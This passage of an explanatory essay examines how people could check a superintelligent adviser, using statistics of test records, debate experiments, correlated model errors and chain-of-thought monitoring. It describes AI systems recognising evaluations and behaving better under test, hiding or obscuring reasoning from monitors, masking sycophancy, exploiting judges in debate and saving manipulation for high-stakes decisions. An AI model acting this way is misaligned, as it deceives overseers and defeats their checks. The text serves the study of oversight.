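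| How much should a benefit a century from now count? | Never, because it is a question of value |

People can partly check advice on allocating resources. An accountant can confirm that a plan uses no more steel than the city has, and within months the council will know whether the deliveries arrived. But nobody will see whether the same steel would have done more good in a hospital. A randomised trial could answer that kind of question for a choice repeated across hundreds of villages, but not for one city's decision about its coastline. Long-term advice is even harder to check, because many people who rely on a sixty-year forecast will die before anyone can tell whether it was right.

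### What a clean record proves

People could still judge the adviser by its record on questions they can check. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of questions and each question is an independent test. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3/n, that chance is about 5 per cent. After n tests without a failure, people can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that:

failure rate < 3/n

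After 10,000 clean answers, the 95% upper limit on the adviser's failure rate is about 300 in a million. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. The true rate may be well below the limit. If every possible failure rate was equally plausible before the tests, the best estimate after 10,000 clean answers is about 100 failures in a million. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise the limit from 300 to about 470 in a million.

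The limit applies only to questions like the ones in the tests. If ten of the 10,000 were about whether to go to war, the adviser has passed only ten tests on that subject, and its failure rate there could be as high as 26 per cent. The tests must also be independent. Ten thousand forecasts about one country's economy in one year may all depend on whether there is a recession, so getting them right proves much less than passing 10,000 unrelated tests.

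MacAskill and Moorhouse hoped that trust earned on checkable questions might carry over to harder ones. That trust should carry over if the adviser uses the same skills and has the same aims in both, but its record on checkable questions can't establish that it does. In the tests of conditional forecasts, skill at one kind of question did not fully transfer even to a closely related kind.

### Tests that the adviser recognises

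An adviser could also behave differently when it knows that someone is testing it. Suppose it has an aim to hide, recognises 90 per cent of tests, and answers honestly in those. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 tests then show its ordinary behaviour, so if it passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3,000 in a million instead of 300. If it recognises every test, a clean record puts no limit on how often it fails in ordinary use.

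Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness, and present AI systems already have it to some degree. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. These results do not establish that models behave differently when they recognise a test.

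Some models also write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more than earlier models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the evaluation company Apollo Research found such remarks in 41 to 51 per cent of its samples, depending on how long it let Astra reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of another model for this reason.

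Recognising a test seems to affect models' behaviour to varying degrees. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. In OpenAI's simulations of its own coding tasks, Astra triggered about 57 per cent fewer serious warnings than GPT-5.6 Sol, even counting only cases where neither model mentioned a test. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quoted Anthropic's finding that some misbehaviour rose modestly when researchers suppressed that model's internal signs of recognising a test.

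Tests of present systems still seem informative, though they may make the systems look somewhat better than they are. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at recognising when it was being tested. Six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its tests does not show that a system is reliable in other settings.

### When checking is easier than finding

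Supporters can reply that people don't need to trust the adviser if they can check each of its answers, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. This is true of some practical questions as well as arithmetic. Suppose a city has 12 tonnes of steel and 12 tonnes of timber. A house takes one tonne of steel and two of timber, a boat takes two of steel and one of timber, and each house or boat is worth 3 points. The adviser recommends four houses and four boats, worth 24 points.

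The adviser can prove that no plan is better by proposing a price of 1 point per tonne for both materials. At those prices, the materials in a house or a boat are worth as much as the finished product, and the city's whole stock of materials is worth 24 points, so no plan can produce more than 24. The council can confirm this in a minute without looking at any other plan.

Every linear programme that has a best plan also has a list of prices that proves the plan is best. A superintelligence could supply such a proof for an economy with millions of goods, and an ordinary computer could check it. People would still have to check the plan's inputs, such as the figures for steel and timber or the assumption that a house is worth as much as a boat.

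Checking an answer is also easier than finding one when software has to pass a known set of tests, or when a claim cites a record that people can look up. Checking that nothing is missing is much harder. A councillor can read a flood study to confirm that the adviser quoted it correctly, but to confirm that the adviser left out no important study, she would have to search for such studies herself. Checking was also hard for the health workers in Kano, even with the patient in front of them.

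People can check a long report by sampling it. If 5 per cent of its claims are false, checking 60 at random will find at least one false claim about 95 per cent of the time. But if the report makes 1,000 claims and the recommendation depends on a single false one, checking 60 at random will find it only 6 per cent of the time.

### Debate between AI systems

A second AI system could look for that one false claim. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed one called debate, in which two equally capable systems defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. If one system relies on a false claim, the other can read all 1,000 claims and point out the false one, so the judge has to examine only that claim. The method depends on the assumption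 that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with people who were not experts in the subjects. Each participant chose between two statements, such as rival accounts of American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

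Reading the debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent. In a comparison group, a single copy of the model argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong. Accuracy in that group fell from 51 to 49 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

The comparison group's result is also a reason to doubt that explanations alone would protect people. Participants who heard the single model's reasons were no better at finding the truth afterward. An explanation helps when people can test its steps for themselves, as they can with the prices for steel and timber.

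Guessing would have been right half the time, so 58 per cent is a modest result. Carro and colleagues raised it to 65 per cent by combining several people's answers into a vote weighted by each person's confidence. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. People's confidence was some guide to whether they were right, because those who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right in 74 per cent of cases. A council using the best of these methods would still be wrong about a third of the time on the questions in the experiment.

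Using AI systems as judges would save people time, but debate did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of Google's small Gemma model from 72 to 48 per cent.

Carro and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments, whose results were mixed too. Debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but when the debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. An adviser with all the records would have that advantage. But in an experiment with an AI judge, debaters trained to win also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A dishonest debater might also make an argument so tangled that its opponent could not show the judge where the error was.

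*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study by Engels and colleagues that tested four kinds of oversight across different gaps in ability between the overseer and the system. Debate worked most often at any given gap, but every method worked less often as the system grew stronger. The gap between a person and a superintelligence would be larger than any researchers have tested. The experiments also used questions with known answers. If two advisers debated whether the barrier would have served the city better, nobody could later find out whether the judges had been right.

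### Three advisers who agree

The council could also consult several separate advisers and follow the majority. Suppose three advisers each err on 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If a council consults three advisers who each err 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority errs 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three err on the same questions, the majority errs 10 per cent of the time, and the council gains nothing by consulting more than one. If half of each adviser's errors come from something that misleads all three and the rest are independent, the majority errs about 5.8 per cent of the time.

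The council would have trouble telling whether the errors are independent or coincide. A unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 times if they are independent, but one time in ten if they coincide, because every answer is then unanimous.

Today's AI systems make many of the same errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both answered a question wrong on one multiple-choice test, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions whose answers later became known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 means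 they rose and fell together perfectly.

If the correlation between any two of N advisers' errors is ρ, together they are worth roughly this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a million copies to less than 1.5.

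A majority vote can even do worse than the best member of the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5 per cent of questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 per cent right. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it. Some of the shared errors in these studies may come from ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

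Consulting several advisers is still useful when they disagree. Either at least one of them is wrong or the evidence supports more than one answer, as can happen when many analysts study one dataset. In both cases the council knows where to look more closely. It would learn more from advisers built by different organisations with different methods than from copies of one system. But all three would lack whatever the records leave out, so they might all misjudge how many residents would accept an offer no one had ever made them.

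### Reading a model's reasoning

People could also examine how the adviser reached its answer. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they reply, and a person or another AI system can check it for signs of deception. Gizmodo reported that researchers, including several from OpenAI, described this in a mid-2025 paper as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems.

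On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the system card, OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some empty or nearly empty, that leave out evidence a reader would need. In one test, researchers gave the model health questions along with a patient's opinion. The opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning looked independent of the opinion, so a reader might mistake sycophancy for impartial medical judgement. But Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so people could learn something from the answer that they would have missed in the reasoning.

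Astra can also write about one thing while working out another. In one example, OpenAI asked it to identify a government official from his nickname and not to reason about the question. The model described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right name. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the competition maths problems that take people 31 minutes. Sol could solve the same share only of problems that take people under four minutes. The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

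OpenAI stressed that its findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside text about something else. For now, people can probably still follow much of the reasoning on problems that need a lot of it, such as drawing up a flood plan. But an adviser might need no reasoning to choose a phrase that flatters a councillor.

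The design of future models could make this worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

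Researchers can also study the activity inside a network, which does not rely on what the model writes. Anthropic reported that this kind of analysis revealed awareness of tests that Claude Mythos 5 did not mention in its text. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

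These methods require access to the system's internals, which its owner might refuse to give a council or a foreign government. Researchers also need to know what they are looking for. They can identify the pattern for "this is a test" because they have thousands of examples of tests to compare with real use. They have no examples of a superintelligence steering a country over twenty years, so they might not recognise the pattern for that.

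### Reversible decisions and staged trust

People can limit how much depends on these checks by choosing plans they can change. Instead of moving both low districts at once, the city could offer flats to two hundred households and keep the land for the barrier. If the adviser predicted that 70 per cent would accept and only 40 per cent did, the council could stop. In the earlier example, learning how residents would respond was worth up to 16 points, so a trial that revealed this would be worth running if its drawbacks came to less than that.

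A trial of this kind involves a real decision, so the adviser could not treat it as an artificial test. But it could still tell that the stakes were low and save any manipulation for a more important decision.

The council could also widen the adviser's role in stages. If the adviser has made n similar decisions without a failure, and a failure would cost L, the expected loss from its next decision is probably below 3L/n. If the council accepts an expected loss of up to €1,000 per decision, then after 300 decisions without a failure it could rely on the adviser where a failure would cost up to €100,000, and after 30,000 it could do so where a failure would cost up to €10 million. This works only if the larger decisions resemble the smaller ones, so a good record on road repairs would not justify relying on the adviser about a war.

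AI companies already give access to some systems in stages, mainly because of security risks. OpenAI restricted the use of Astra for an initial period before letting its staff use it widely as a coding assistant. It also planned to offer the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first.

People can reverse a decision only if they still have an alternative. If the city dismissed its planners because the adviser did their work better, and later discovered a serious mistake, it might have nobody able to draw up another plan. Employing some planners to keep their skills current would cost money every year, even if the adviser never failed.

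Staged trust is also slow. A city can try out a relocation scheme over five years, but it would take decades to learn whether the new district lasted as a community. In the accelerated crisis that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined, President Kennedy could not test his answer on a small scale or reverse it, so he would have to judge how far to trust the adviser by its record on other questions.
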